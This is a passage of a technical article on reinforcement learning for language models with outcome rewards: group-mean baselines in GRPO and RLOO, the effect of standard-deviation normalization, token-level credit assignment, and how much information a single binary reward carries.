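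The limitation comes from the fixed group size, which *Reinforce-Ada* changes by spending more rollouts on harder prompts. A prompt with p = 0.01 needs about 230 rollouts for a 90% chance of at least one success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) avoids the extra rollouts by keeping the group at 16 and enlarging the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts. This change adds fewer than 30 lines of code to *DAPO*.

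### Why the group mean can replace a value network

The value network in PPO is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train with an outcome reward because, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, usually only the last token receives a score, yet the network has to predict accurately at every token.

A baseline for the whole response needs only one number per prompt, the success probability p. The fraction of successes among a few rollouts estimates p directly, without training a second network or carrying over errors from an earlier version of the model. The estimate is crude for small groups. With G = 8 rollouts and p = 0.25, the group mean has a standard deviation of 0.15, so it is often 0.125 or 0.375.

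Tests outside language show the same trade-off. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to simulated control tasks by averaging the rewards that parallel attempts earned from each time step onwards. On a spacecraft-landing task, PPO scored higher with four parallel attempts (118 against 74), and the group method scored higher with 128 attempts (257 against 201). PPO's learned critic can pool experience from earlier updates, which helps most when each new batch is small.

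The group mean appears to break the first section's rule that a baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it corrects, because it includes that response's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this by using the mean reward of the other G − 1 rollouts as the baseline for each rollout. This makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models and credits it to Kool and colleagues (2019).

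In the worked group, one of the other seven rollouts is correct for each correct rollout. Its leave-one-out baseline is therefore 1/7, and its advantage is 6/7, or 0.857. For each wrong rollout, two of the other seven are correct, so its advantage is −2/7, or −0.286. Subtracting the full group mean instead gives 0.75 and −0.25 before division by the standard deviation. Both leave-one-out values are larger in magnitude by a factor of 8/7.

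The same happens in every group. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the two baselines are equivalent up to a factor of G/(G − 1), which a change in the learning rate can absorb. Including a rollout's own reward therefore makes the average gradient 12.5% shorter for groups of 8 and 1.6% shorter for groups of 64, without changing its direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLOO and GRPO differ in practice mainly in whether they clip and where they put the KL penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, does change the gradient's direction when a batch contains several prompts.

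### A comparison with a perfect baseline

Zhou and colleagues asked how much a learner loses by estimating the baseline from a group instead of knowing it exactly. Their main analysis uses the leave-one-out version and omits the division by the standard deviation, the clip and the KL penalty. It starts by rewriting the gradient estimate for one prompt as an average over pairs of rollouts:

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(\psi_i-\psi_j)(r_i-r_j).$$

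Here ψ<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole response y<sub>i</sub>, the direction that makes that response more likely. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic, and its theory dates from 1948. With a single reward per response, the model learns only from pairs whose rewards differ. Of the 28 pairs in the worked group, one has two successes and 15 have two failures, so these 16 contribute zero. Each of the other 12 moves the model towards a correct response and away from a wrong one.

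Zhou and colleagues compare this estimate with two others that differ only in the baseline. One has no baseline. The other uses an "oracle" that knows V(x), the model's true average reward on the prompt x, at every moment of training. They show that the error of the group estimate splits into two uncorrelated parts: the error the oracle would make on the same rollouts, and an extra part that comes from having to estimate V(x). The mean squared error is

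$$\frac{\mathrm{trace}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{oracle}}}{G}+O\!\left(\frac{\mathbb E\|\psi\|^2}{G^2}\right),$$

where Σ<sub>oracle</sub> describes the noise in the oracle's estimate from a single rollout. The extra part shrinks with the square of the group size, so in large groups it becomes negligible next to the oracle's own error. As a rough guide, it adds 1/(G − 1) to the oracle's squared error if the size of ψ is unrelated to the reward and the noise is much larger than the true gradient. That is 14% for groups of 8 and 1.6% for groups of 64.

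They checked this on 500 arithmetic questions with three set-ups of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The estimate without a baseline was always the noisiest. The group estimate was already close to the oracle's at G = 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it at G = 32 and above.

They also prove that, in large groups, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt gives a smaller error, provided the squared size of ψ is uncorrelated with the reward. This condition could fail if wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, since longer responses usually have larger gradients.

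The same analysis gives a rule for choosing G. A developer who can afford N rollouts per update has to divide them between B prompts and G rollouts on each, with N = B × G. The error bound is

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}=\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big),$$

where c<sub>1</sub> measures how much the gradient differs between prompts, c<sub>2</sub> the oracle's noise and c<sub>3</sub> the size of the extra part. Larger groups estimate the baseline better but leave room for fewer prompts. The sum is smallest at G* = √(c<sub>3</sub>/c<sub>1</sub>), which doesn't depend on N. A developer with ten times the budget should therefore use ten times as many prompts and the same group size.

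This rule has little experimental support. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, a group size of 32 gave the best average accuracy at every checkpoint but the first, but Zhou and colleagues say most of the differences were not statistically significant with five runs per setting. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they ran each setting only once. The best size was 64 for budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts but 128 for 4,096, and accuracy at the smallest budget varied between 74.9% and 78.2% with no steady trend. The rule also minimises an upper bound on the error, so the real optimum could be different.

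The oracle in this comparison knows only the value of the prompt, not how the chance of success changes during the response, so the comparison doesn't prove that outcome rewards solve credit assignment. Suppose p = 0.25 and a rollout makes a fatal mistake at token 100 of 10,000. The prompt-level oracle gives −0.25 to all 10,000 tokens. An oracle that knew the value after every token would give −0.25 to the mistake and 0 to everything after it, because by then nothing could change the result. Both are correct on average, but the second can be much less noisy. Zhou and colleagues show that a group of rollouts is nearly as good as perfect knowledge of p, but they don't show how much a learner would gain from knowing more than p. In the framework of Chen, Zhong and colleagues, GRPO is the special case in which all states share a single baseline.

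### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

If q is the share of correct rollouts in a group, the gradient estimate without the division simplifies to

$$q(1-q)\,(\bar\psi_{+}-\bar\psi_{-}),$$

where ψ̄<sub>+</sub> is the average of ψ over the correct rollouts and ψ̄<sub>−</sub> the average over the wrong ones. Extra rollouts improve the estimate of this one difference. This may be why Mishra and colleagues found that the gradients of a group varied along only about two directions, whether it had two, four or eight rollouts. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when half of the rollouts succeed and falls to zero at both ends, so prompts of medium difficulty have the most influence. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a natural curriculum.

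Dividing by the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), changes the factor to √(q(1 − q)). For very large groups, q approaches p and the gradient for one prompt becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that this is the gradient of a different objective. The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is

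$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

so GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, while REINFORCE maximises the average of p. Both functions rise with p, but the arcsine is steeper near 0 and 1. An increase from 1% to 2% on one prompt adds 0.083 to GRPO's objective, and an increase from 50% to 51% on another adds only 0.020. For REINFORCE the two are worth the same.

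Davis and Recht show that several other methods fit the same pattern. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct responses in a group, approximately maximises the logarithm of p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log odds. The table shows the weight of a small rise in p under each objective, relative to the same rise at p = 0.5.

| Method, with very large groups | Objective for one prompt | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
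|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin(√p) | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Division by the variance | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 25 |

These weights make a small rise in p count more on hard prompts, but such a rise is also harder to achieve there, so hard prompts don't necessarily dominate GRPO's updates. If the difference ψ̄<sub>+</sub> − ψ̄<sub>−</sub> is about equally large on two prompts, then without the division, one with p = 0.01 contributes about a twenty-fifth as much as one with p = 0.5. With the division, it contributes about a fifth as much.

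The effect is even weaker in groups of ordinary size. When a prompt is very hard, a mixed group nearly always contains exactly one success, whose advantage is √(G − 1). Under Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups, the weight on such a prompt never exceeds that value, however small p becomes. A nearly impossible prompt gets only about 1.4 times the weight of one with p = 0.5 in groups of 8, and about four times the weight in groups of 64. Implementations also add a constant to the standard deviation, which brings the objective closer to plain p if the constant is large enough.

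It isn't clear that the arcsine is a better objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They compare the choice to that between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one varies by task. If there is only one prompt, all of the functions have the same maximum, and a sufficiently flexible model could reach p = 1 on every prompt under any of them. But in practice developers stop training long before p reaches 1 everywhere, and progress on one prompt may reduce accuracy on another, so the weights on the prompts can affect the final model. Some later versions of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, drop the division.

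### Is the group estimate biased against hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that GRPO systematically undervalues correct answers to hard prompts and penalizes wrong answers to easy ones too lightly. Their analysis covers only mixed groups, since the others cause no update. A mixed group contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 1/G even when p is far smaller. If p = 0.1 and G = 8, the mean of mixed groups averages 0.176 instead of 0.1. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct response gets an advantage of 0.79 on average instead of 0.9. For prompts with p below 1/G, they prove that the group's advantage estimate is always too low.

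The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the average update neglects hard prompts. With p = 0.1, about 43% of groups contain only failures, and their mean of 0 underestimates p. Over all groups, the group mean averages exactly 0.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unbiased when it isn't restricted to mixed groups. The shortfall from 0.9 to 0.79 is the factor of 7/8 from the comparison with RLOO, which scales the average gradient of easy and hard prompts equally.

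GRPO's division by the standard deviation does introduce a distortion. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the formula for very large groups gives a correct response an advantage of √(0.99/0.01), or 9.9. In a group of 8 with one success, the correct response gets only 2.65, which is the √(G − 1) limit again. Yang and colleagues prove that the division does not remove the bias they describe. Whether the distortion is a fault depends on the developer's objective. A group of 8 gives hard prompts too little weight for the arcsine objective, but still slightly too much for plain p.

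Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's accuracy across batches and gives more weight to prompts that are hard by that standard. The correction improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. These gains are evidence that extra weight on hard prompts can help, but the correction also changes the objective, so they don't show that correcting bias was the reason.

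### Rare correct answers

Plyusov and colleagues focus on correct answers that are missing from the group. As the previous section described, these can become rarer while accuracy rises. To illustrate this, they simulate a policy that chooses among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct actions lost probability to a few others. At a group size of 131,072, which is larger than the number of actions, almost no correct actions lost probability.

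Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − q)<sup>γ</sup>, where q is again the share of correct rollouts and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 1, a group with two successes out of eight keeps 75% of its weight and one with six successes keeps 25%. In very large groups, the same setting changes GRPO's weight on a prompt from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to √((1 − p)/p), which removes the extra weight on nearly solved prompts but keeps it on nearly impossible ones.

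The remedy also works with other group-based methods. With Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight, it raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 69.3% to 72.5% for DAPO and from 73.2% to 76.8% for CISPO. On AIME 2025, Plyusov and colleagues found that it achieved about the same pass@256 with 8 rollouts per prompt as plain GRPO did with 32. These results suggest that the choice of weights matters, at least for a developer who cares about the variety of solutions as well as average accuracy. The remedy doesn't help with a correct answer that the model never samples, because changing a group's weight cannot add an answer to the group.

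### Wrong answers that are better than their peers

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that comparing answers only with one another can reward a wrong one. Suppose a judge grades four wrong answers −2, −2, −2 and −1. The mean grade is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 before division by the standard deviation, and training makes it more likely. This tends to happen early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail.

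CoRPO's baseline is the group mean or the lowest grade that counts as correct, whichever is higher. If that grade is 0, the four answers get advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1, so all of them become less likely. Once the group mean rises above the lowest correct grade, CoRPO works like GRPO and compares correct answers with one another. Garg and colleagues used both methods to train 8-billion-parameter models to judge solutions. The CoRPO model did better than the GRPO model on mathematics after training on code, and on code after training on mathematics.

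The floor makes less difference to the average gradient than the example suggests. While group means stay below the floor, CoRPO's baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient. So over many samples, the answer graded −1 still gains probability relative to those graded −2. In a single batch, though, GRPO moves probability towards the best of the sampled failures, while CoRPO moves it away from all of them and towards answers the model has not yet tried. CoRPO's update resembles that of the method in the previous section that gave every wrong answer −1 and subtracted no average.

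With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, a wrong answer cannot get a positive advantage, because it scores 0 and the group mean is never below 0. It can get one when a developer replaces pass or fail with finer grades to give the model more information. Rewarding the best wrong answers is useful if their grades measure real progress towards a solution, but if the grades reflect the judge's taste, GRPO trains the model to produce the kind of wrong answer the judge grades highly.

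## Why giving every token the same credit can still work

All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a single rollout is not enough to distinguish the tokens that determined the answer from those that only ended a sentence. But each update averages over many rollouts, and in that average a token gains probability only if choosing it makes success more likely.

### A noisy estimate for each token

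Consider one place in a response, t. Let V<sub>t</sub> be the average reward of rollouts that start with the tokens before that place, and Q<sub>t</sub> the average reward of those that also continue with the token the model drew there. The true advantage of that token is A<sub>t</sub> = Q<sub>t</sub> − V<sub>t</sub>. Training doesn't know these values and uses R − b, the reward minus the baseline. If the model finished the response from this token many times, R − b would average

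$$\mathbb{E}[R-b\mid x,y_{\le t}]=Q_t-b=A_t+(V_t-b).$$

The extra term, V<sub>t</sub> − b, can be large. If the first half of a solution has raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.8, the term adds 0.55 to the average credit of the next token. But it depends only on the tokens before place t, so it adds the same amount whichever token the model draws there. The first section explained why an equal push on every possible response cancels out. The same holds for the possible tokens v at a single place:

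$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Only A<sub>t</sub> contributes to the average update. For the purpose of the gradient, reward minus baseline is therefore an unbiased single-sample estimate of each token's advantage. A token that doesn't affect success has Q<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t</sub>, so its updates average to zero, while those of a decisive token do not. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but this scales the credit of every token in a group by the same factor, so their relative credit doesn't change.

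Mishra and colleagues derive this cancellation, yet they describe uniform credit as a failure of credit assignment. Their theorem concerns the number that training assigns to each token in a rollout. This number is the same for every token, but the advantage it estimates varies between tokens.

Giving every token the same credit increases variance. A correct rollout makes every irrelevant token in it more likely, and other rollouts have to undo this. A more detailed baseline could reduce the noise. According to a proposition that Chen, Zhong and colleagues cite, the baseline may depend on everything written before the token, so subtracting V<sub>t</sub>, if it were known, would add no bias. PPO trains a value network to estimate V<sub>t</sub>. In their control tasks, Chen, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar states into bins, gave each bin its own baseline, and found that bins could be too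 fine as well as too coarse, presumably because fine bins leave few samples for each estimate.

### One decisive token among 1,001

A small example shows how much noise equal credit adds. Suppose a response has 1,001 tokens, each an independent choice between two options. One token determines the reward, which is 1 if that token is right and 0 otherwise. The model gets it right with probability 0.25. The other 1,000 tokens have no effect. Each token has its own parameter, the log odds of one of its options, and the baseline is 0.25.

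For the decisive token, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 when the model draws the right option and −0.25 when it draws the wrong one. A success contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A failure contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625, which is also positive, because making the wrong option less likely makes the right one more likely. The expected update is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875.

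For an irrelevant token with two equally likely options, the gradient is +0.5 or −0.5 regardless of the reward, so the expected update is zero. The update's standard deviation is √(0.1875 × 0.25) = 0.217 for one rollout. Averaging over 64 rollouts divides this by eight, to 0.027, which is about a seventh of the signal on the decisive token. Across all 1,000 irrelevant tokens, however, the noise has a norm (the length of the combined vector) of √1,000 × 0.027 = 0.86, more than four times the signal.

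Now suppose pretraining has led the model to give one option a 99% probability at each irrelevant token. The model almost always draws that option, and the gradient for it is only 0.01. The table compares the two cases.

| With 64 rollouts | Irrelevant tokens at 50/50 | Irrelevant tokens at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected update on the decisive token | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Noise on one irrelevant token | 0.027 | 0.0054 |
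| Norm of the noise on all 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Typical alignment of the update with the true gradient (1 = perfect) | 0.21 | 0.74 |

When a model is 99% certain of each token, 1,000 irrelevant tokens produce as much noise as 40 coin flips. Assigning credit within a response is easier than its length suggests, because a confident model makes far fewer real decisions than it writes tokens, and most of the noise comes from those decisions.

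Repetition also helps, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a baseline that follows the success rate, 100 updates raise the probability of the decisive token from 25% to about 76%, while the probability of an irrelevant token that started at 50% typically drifts by less than one percentage point.

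The example's most important omission is shared parameters. In the example, noise on an irrelevant token is harmless because it moves a parameter that doesn't affect success. In a language model, the same weights produce every token, so noise from a comma can disturb the weights that a decisive step needs. Sharing doesn't create a bias, because each irrelevant token's contribution still averages to zero, but it can make learning much slower. In the extreme case where the contributions of all 1,001 tokens add up in one weight, it would take about 1,300 rollouts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal with 50/50 tokens, and about 53 with 99% tokens. A real network lies somewhere between this extreme and separate parameters. Sharing can also strengthen the signal, because a skill such as keeping track of signs matters on many prompts, and all of them train the same weights.

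The example also has only one decisive token. In a real solution, a later step can fail even after a good choice. If the response succeeds only 20% of the time after the right choice, the expected update on that choice falls to 0.0375. The noise on a 50/50 token falls by less, to 0.014, so the expected update is now less than three times the noise. Uniform credit therefore works worst when many uncertain choices all have to go right, which is also when successes are rare.

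### How many tokens are real decisions?

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 for a coin flip. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it on more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, equivalent to 99.9% certainty in a two-way choice. Only 20% exceeded 0.672, roughly a 60/40 choice. The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of the argument, such as "suppose", "however" and "wait", while the least uncertain ones completed words or expressions.

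Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to pretraining and to the need for readable text. They contrast it with traditional reinforcement learning, where a policy often adds the same amount of randomness to every action. A robot controlled that way would be closer to the first column of the table than to the second. The pattern also persists after training. At the end of a run with Qwen3-14B, 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth.

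If most tokens contribute little, training should work without them. Wang and colleagues tested this with DAPO by keeping only the updates for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They still used the outcome reward and gave uniform credit to the tokens they kept. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 53.7% to 54.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

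This supports the view that most of the useful signal comes from a minority of tokens, but it doesn't prove that the 32-billion-parameter model improved because of less noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping the confident tokens helped the model explore, and its responses also became about 24% longer, which may have raised accuracy by itself. They consider their results with a Llama model less convincing because its accuracy was low under both methods.

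Even when every token gets the same credit and none are filtered out, tokens the model was confident about get small updates. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the update to a sampled token's score (its logit) is proportional to the token's advantage times (1 − its probability). With the same advantage, the score of a token sampled at probability 0.5 therefore changes 500 times as much as that of one sampled at 0.999.

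The trained models match what this would predict. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compares the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with outcome rewards. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for a version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a version trained with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed many more positions, so not all training changes so few.

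The same paper tested whether the few changed positions account for the gains. The base model wrote most of each response, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. With SimpleRL, substituting 38 tokens per response, or under 4%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. With DAPO, reaching 44% took about 280 tokens, or 7.8%. Substituting 29 base-model tokens into SimpleRL's responses was enough to lower its accuracy to about 8%. Uniform credit had therefore strongly changed predictions at only a few positions, and those changes accounted for the improvement. However, finding these positions required the trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have identified them before training.

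Entropy is only a rough guide to where the decisions are. He and colleagues prove that the information a token shares with the outcome, given the text before it, cannot exceed the token's entropy, but for many tokens it is far lower. For example, a model may be undecided between "thus" and "so" when the choice has no effect on the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, add that entropy can be high even when one token is the clear favourite. If one token has a probability of 80% and 2,000 others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.0 nats, nearly three times that of a coin flip. They measure the gap between the two most likely tokens instead, but do not claim that it finds decisive steps better than entropy does.

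Tokens the model is confident about can also matter when there are many of them. In the earlier example of a 50-step solution with 98% reliability per step, the model fails 64% of the time, and every failure comes from a choice with an entropy of only about 0.1. Training has to correct those choices too. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about.

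He and colleagues separated the updates of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by token entropy and by whether the response was correct, then trained on one kind at a time. Updates on confident tokens helped early but soon stopped helping. Among correct responses, training on confident tokens took about 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain ones to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024. This result comes from one model and 30 problems, but it is stronger evidence than a ranking of tokens by some score, because He and colleagues changed the training itself. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that such rankings can show only correlation.

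### The whole response as a single action

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one action, receives a reward, and the round ends. Training with an outcome reward fits this description if we treat the prompt as the situation in which the learner chooses and the entire response as its one action. The reward then belongs to that action, so there is no credit to divide among the tokens.

This view and the token-by-token view give exactly the same update. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying the response's gradient by a number multiplies each token's gradient by that same number. This is why the previous section could describe each rollout by a single direction, ψ<sub>i</sub>.

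The bandit view doesn't explain why learning from a few responses helps with others. The example above has more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible responses, and when each token is a 50/50 choice, the model would practically never write the same response twice. A learner that kept a separate score for every response would gain nothing from 64 of them. The policy learns because all the responses share the parameter for the decisive token, so each rollout is evidence about every response that makes the same choice. Comparing responses that share some choices provides the division of credit that seemed unnecessary.

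Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO suits only single responses because, in a task with several turns and a reward after each, its advantage estimate has a bias that grows with the number of turns. The estimate counts rewards from earlier turns and ignores how promising the current state is. But both errors depend only on what happened before the current choice, so they cancel out of the average gradient, just as V<sub>t</sub> − b does. They still make the gradient noisier, which can be a serious problem over many turns.

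### Is GRPO secretly a process reward model?

Rollouts in a group can share their opening tokens as well as parameters. When they do, GRPO gives the shared tokens their own reward, as Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. They use "process reward model" more broadly than elsewhere in this literature, to mean any rule that assigns rewards to parts of a response, learned or not.

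In their example, three of six responses begin with the tokens J, K, L. These three earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each. The updates from the first three responses apply to the same tokens in the same context, so they add up to three times the update from their average reward of 0.33, which is below the group mean of 0.42. After the responses diverge, each token gets credit only from the responses that still share it, and eventually from just one. The average reward of the responses that pass through a step is a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate from random samples) of that step's value. Many process reward methods collect extra samples to compute the same kind of estimate.

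The theorem assumes a single update per batch and *DAPO*'s equal weighting of tokens. It regroups the terms in GRPO's sum, so it shows how the method already works and adds no information. How fine the hidden rewards are depends on how much the responses overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six responses and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups, but two responses that share only their first word count as overlapping. As a rough guide, if every fifth token is a coin flip and the rest are certain, two responses diverge after about ten tokens on average. In a solution of several thousand tokens, nearly all the credit would then come from single responses. Real openings may be more predictable, and Sullivan and Koller report that overlap increased strongly during training.

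They see a flaw in the hidden rewards. In the example, J, K and L lose probability even though the best response in the group begins with them. A toy experiment with GPT-2 shows that this can make a model abandon the best response. The model chose left or right four times, and one path earned +1. In one version, every other path with the same first move earned −1, and every path that began with the other move earned +0.7. The model found the best path early in training but had abandoned it by the end in all five runs.

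More precise credit would not have prevented this. If the model chooses evenly at each branch, the first move towards the best path leads to an average reward of −0.75, so its true advantage is strongly negative. Even a learner that knew the exact value of every step under the current policy would avoid that move, because its advantage depends on what the model would currently do next, and the model hasn't yet learned to continue correctly.

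### Wrong steps in correct solutions

Karpathy complained that when an attempt succeeds, training also reinforces its wrong turns. He is right about a single rollout. But the same wrong turns also appear in failed attempts, usually more often, so averaged over many rollouts, training tends to discourage them.

Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in half of its attempts. It succeeds 10% of the time after the mistake and 40% of the time without it, so its overall success rate is p = 0.25. The table shows the average result for 64 rollouts, before any division by the standard deviation.

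| | Rollouts | Successes, +0.75 each | Failures, −0.25 each | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the slip | 32 | 3.2 | 28.8 | −4.8 |
| Without the slip | 32 | 12.8 | 19.2 | +4.8 |

Training reinforces the slip in about three rollouts and discourages it in about 29. Even training only on the successful rollouts would make the slip rarer, because it occurs in half of all rollouts but in only a fifth of the successful ones.

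The comparison also avoids the confounding that can affect ordinary correlations. The model samples each token at random given the text so far, so each position in a response works like a small randomised experiment. If the model tends to write a harmless phrase after a mistake, training doesn't, on average, penalise the phrase for the mistake, because the comparison is only between tokens that could have followed the same text.

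With few successes, an update can still reinforce a mistake by chance. If three attempts in a hundred succeed, as in Karpathy's example, and the slip again occurs in a fifth of successes on average, then at least two of the three contain it about 10% of the time. In those cases, the update would make the slip more likely. Later batches and other prompts should correct this, but a model can pick up some bad habits during training.

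Averaging fails entirely when the flaw is correlated with success. Suppose that a model can guess an answer from the pattern of the question, which works 40% of the time, or derive it, which works 30% of the time because a long derivation leaves room for arithmetic errors. Guessing has a positive advantage, and more rollouts only make the estimate of that advantage more precise. Perfect credit assignment would also reinforce guessing, since guessing earns more reward. The problem is that the reward measures only whether the final answer is correct. A step-correctness label could penalise the guess because it carries information that the outcome reward lacks.

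Flaws that don't affect the answer are a milder problem. Their updates average to zero, so training neither strengthens nor removes them, apart from random drift. If the model always recovers from an error and gets the prompt right, every answer in a group earns the same reward and the error stays. This may not matter to a user who needs only the answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to check the reasoning or learn from it.

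Reinforcing a wrong step might even be useful if the model goes on to correct it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made this argument in its 2025 technical report on Kimi k1.5, as a reason for training without a value network. When a model can take either a correct next step or a flawed one, an accurate value network would give the flawed step a negative advantage and discourage it. But Moonshot argues that exploring the flawed step is valuable as long as the model recovers, because the model then learns a pattern of trial and error that it can use on hard problems.

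The mathematics of uniform credit weakens this argument. In the table above, the slip receives an average credit of −0.15 per rollout, or −4.8 over 32 rollouts. An accurate value network would also assign it −0.15, so uniform credit discourages the slip just as much on average, but with more noise. Accurate values would also reward the recovery. If the chance of success rises from 10% after the slip to nearly 100% after the correction, the correction has an advantage of about +0.9. Uniform credit gives both the slip and the correction +0.75 in that rollout, so other rollouts are needed to separate them.

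A narrower version of the argument still holds. Accurate credit may remove slips sooner, so the model gets less practice at correcting them, and it will still make some on harder problems. The argument is stronger against step-correctness labels if training uses them to deduct reward for every invalid step. The model then loses reward for an error it recovers from, even when the final answer is right, so it may learn to avoid uncertain attempts. An outcome reward doesn't penalize a false start that the model always corrects.

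## How much one success or failure can teach

Averaging over many rollouts can separate useful tokens from irrelevant ones, but each rollout adds only one result, right or wrong. Karpathy's straw metaphor is partly a complaint about how little can be learned from such a result, and information theory sets an exact upper limit on that amount.

### The most that one result can reveal

A result that had probability q carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits of information, so a coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about ten. On average, an outcome reward of 0 or 1 therefore carries

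$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

bits, a quantity called the binary entropy. Here p is the best available estimate of the success probability before the rollout starts. The length of the response doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for ten tokens as for a million.

| Success probability p | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average, h(p) | Attempts per bit |
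|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 47,000 |

On a hard prompt, a success is very informative but rare, and most attempts are failures that provide almost no information because they were nearly certain. The average information per attempt is the same for success rates of p and 1 − p, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time yields only 0.08 bits per attempt, the same as one it solves 1% of the time.

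Much of this information can be useless for learning. Suppose a model can start a problem in two ways, one of which leads to success 40% of the time and the other 10%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. To the learner, an attempt with either opening has a 25% chance of success, so the result carries 0.81 bits. Only 0.09 of those bits are about which opening is better, and the rest reflect luck later in the solution. The learner therefore needs at least about 11 attempts to identify the better opening.

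An algorithm may also not use all of the information. At p = 0.01, a group of eight failures carries about 0.12 bits, but plain GRPO doesn't use them.

### From bits per attempt to bits per token

The limit looks much worse next to pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares how much information each method provides per token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the next token can give up to about 16 bits to a model that knows nothing, and Ord estimates about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. For reinforcement learning on hard reasoning problems, he assumes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per million tokens. By these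 figures, pretraining offers more than 30,000 times as much information per token as training on reasoning problems, and more than three million times as much as training on the longer tasks.

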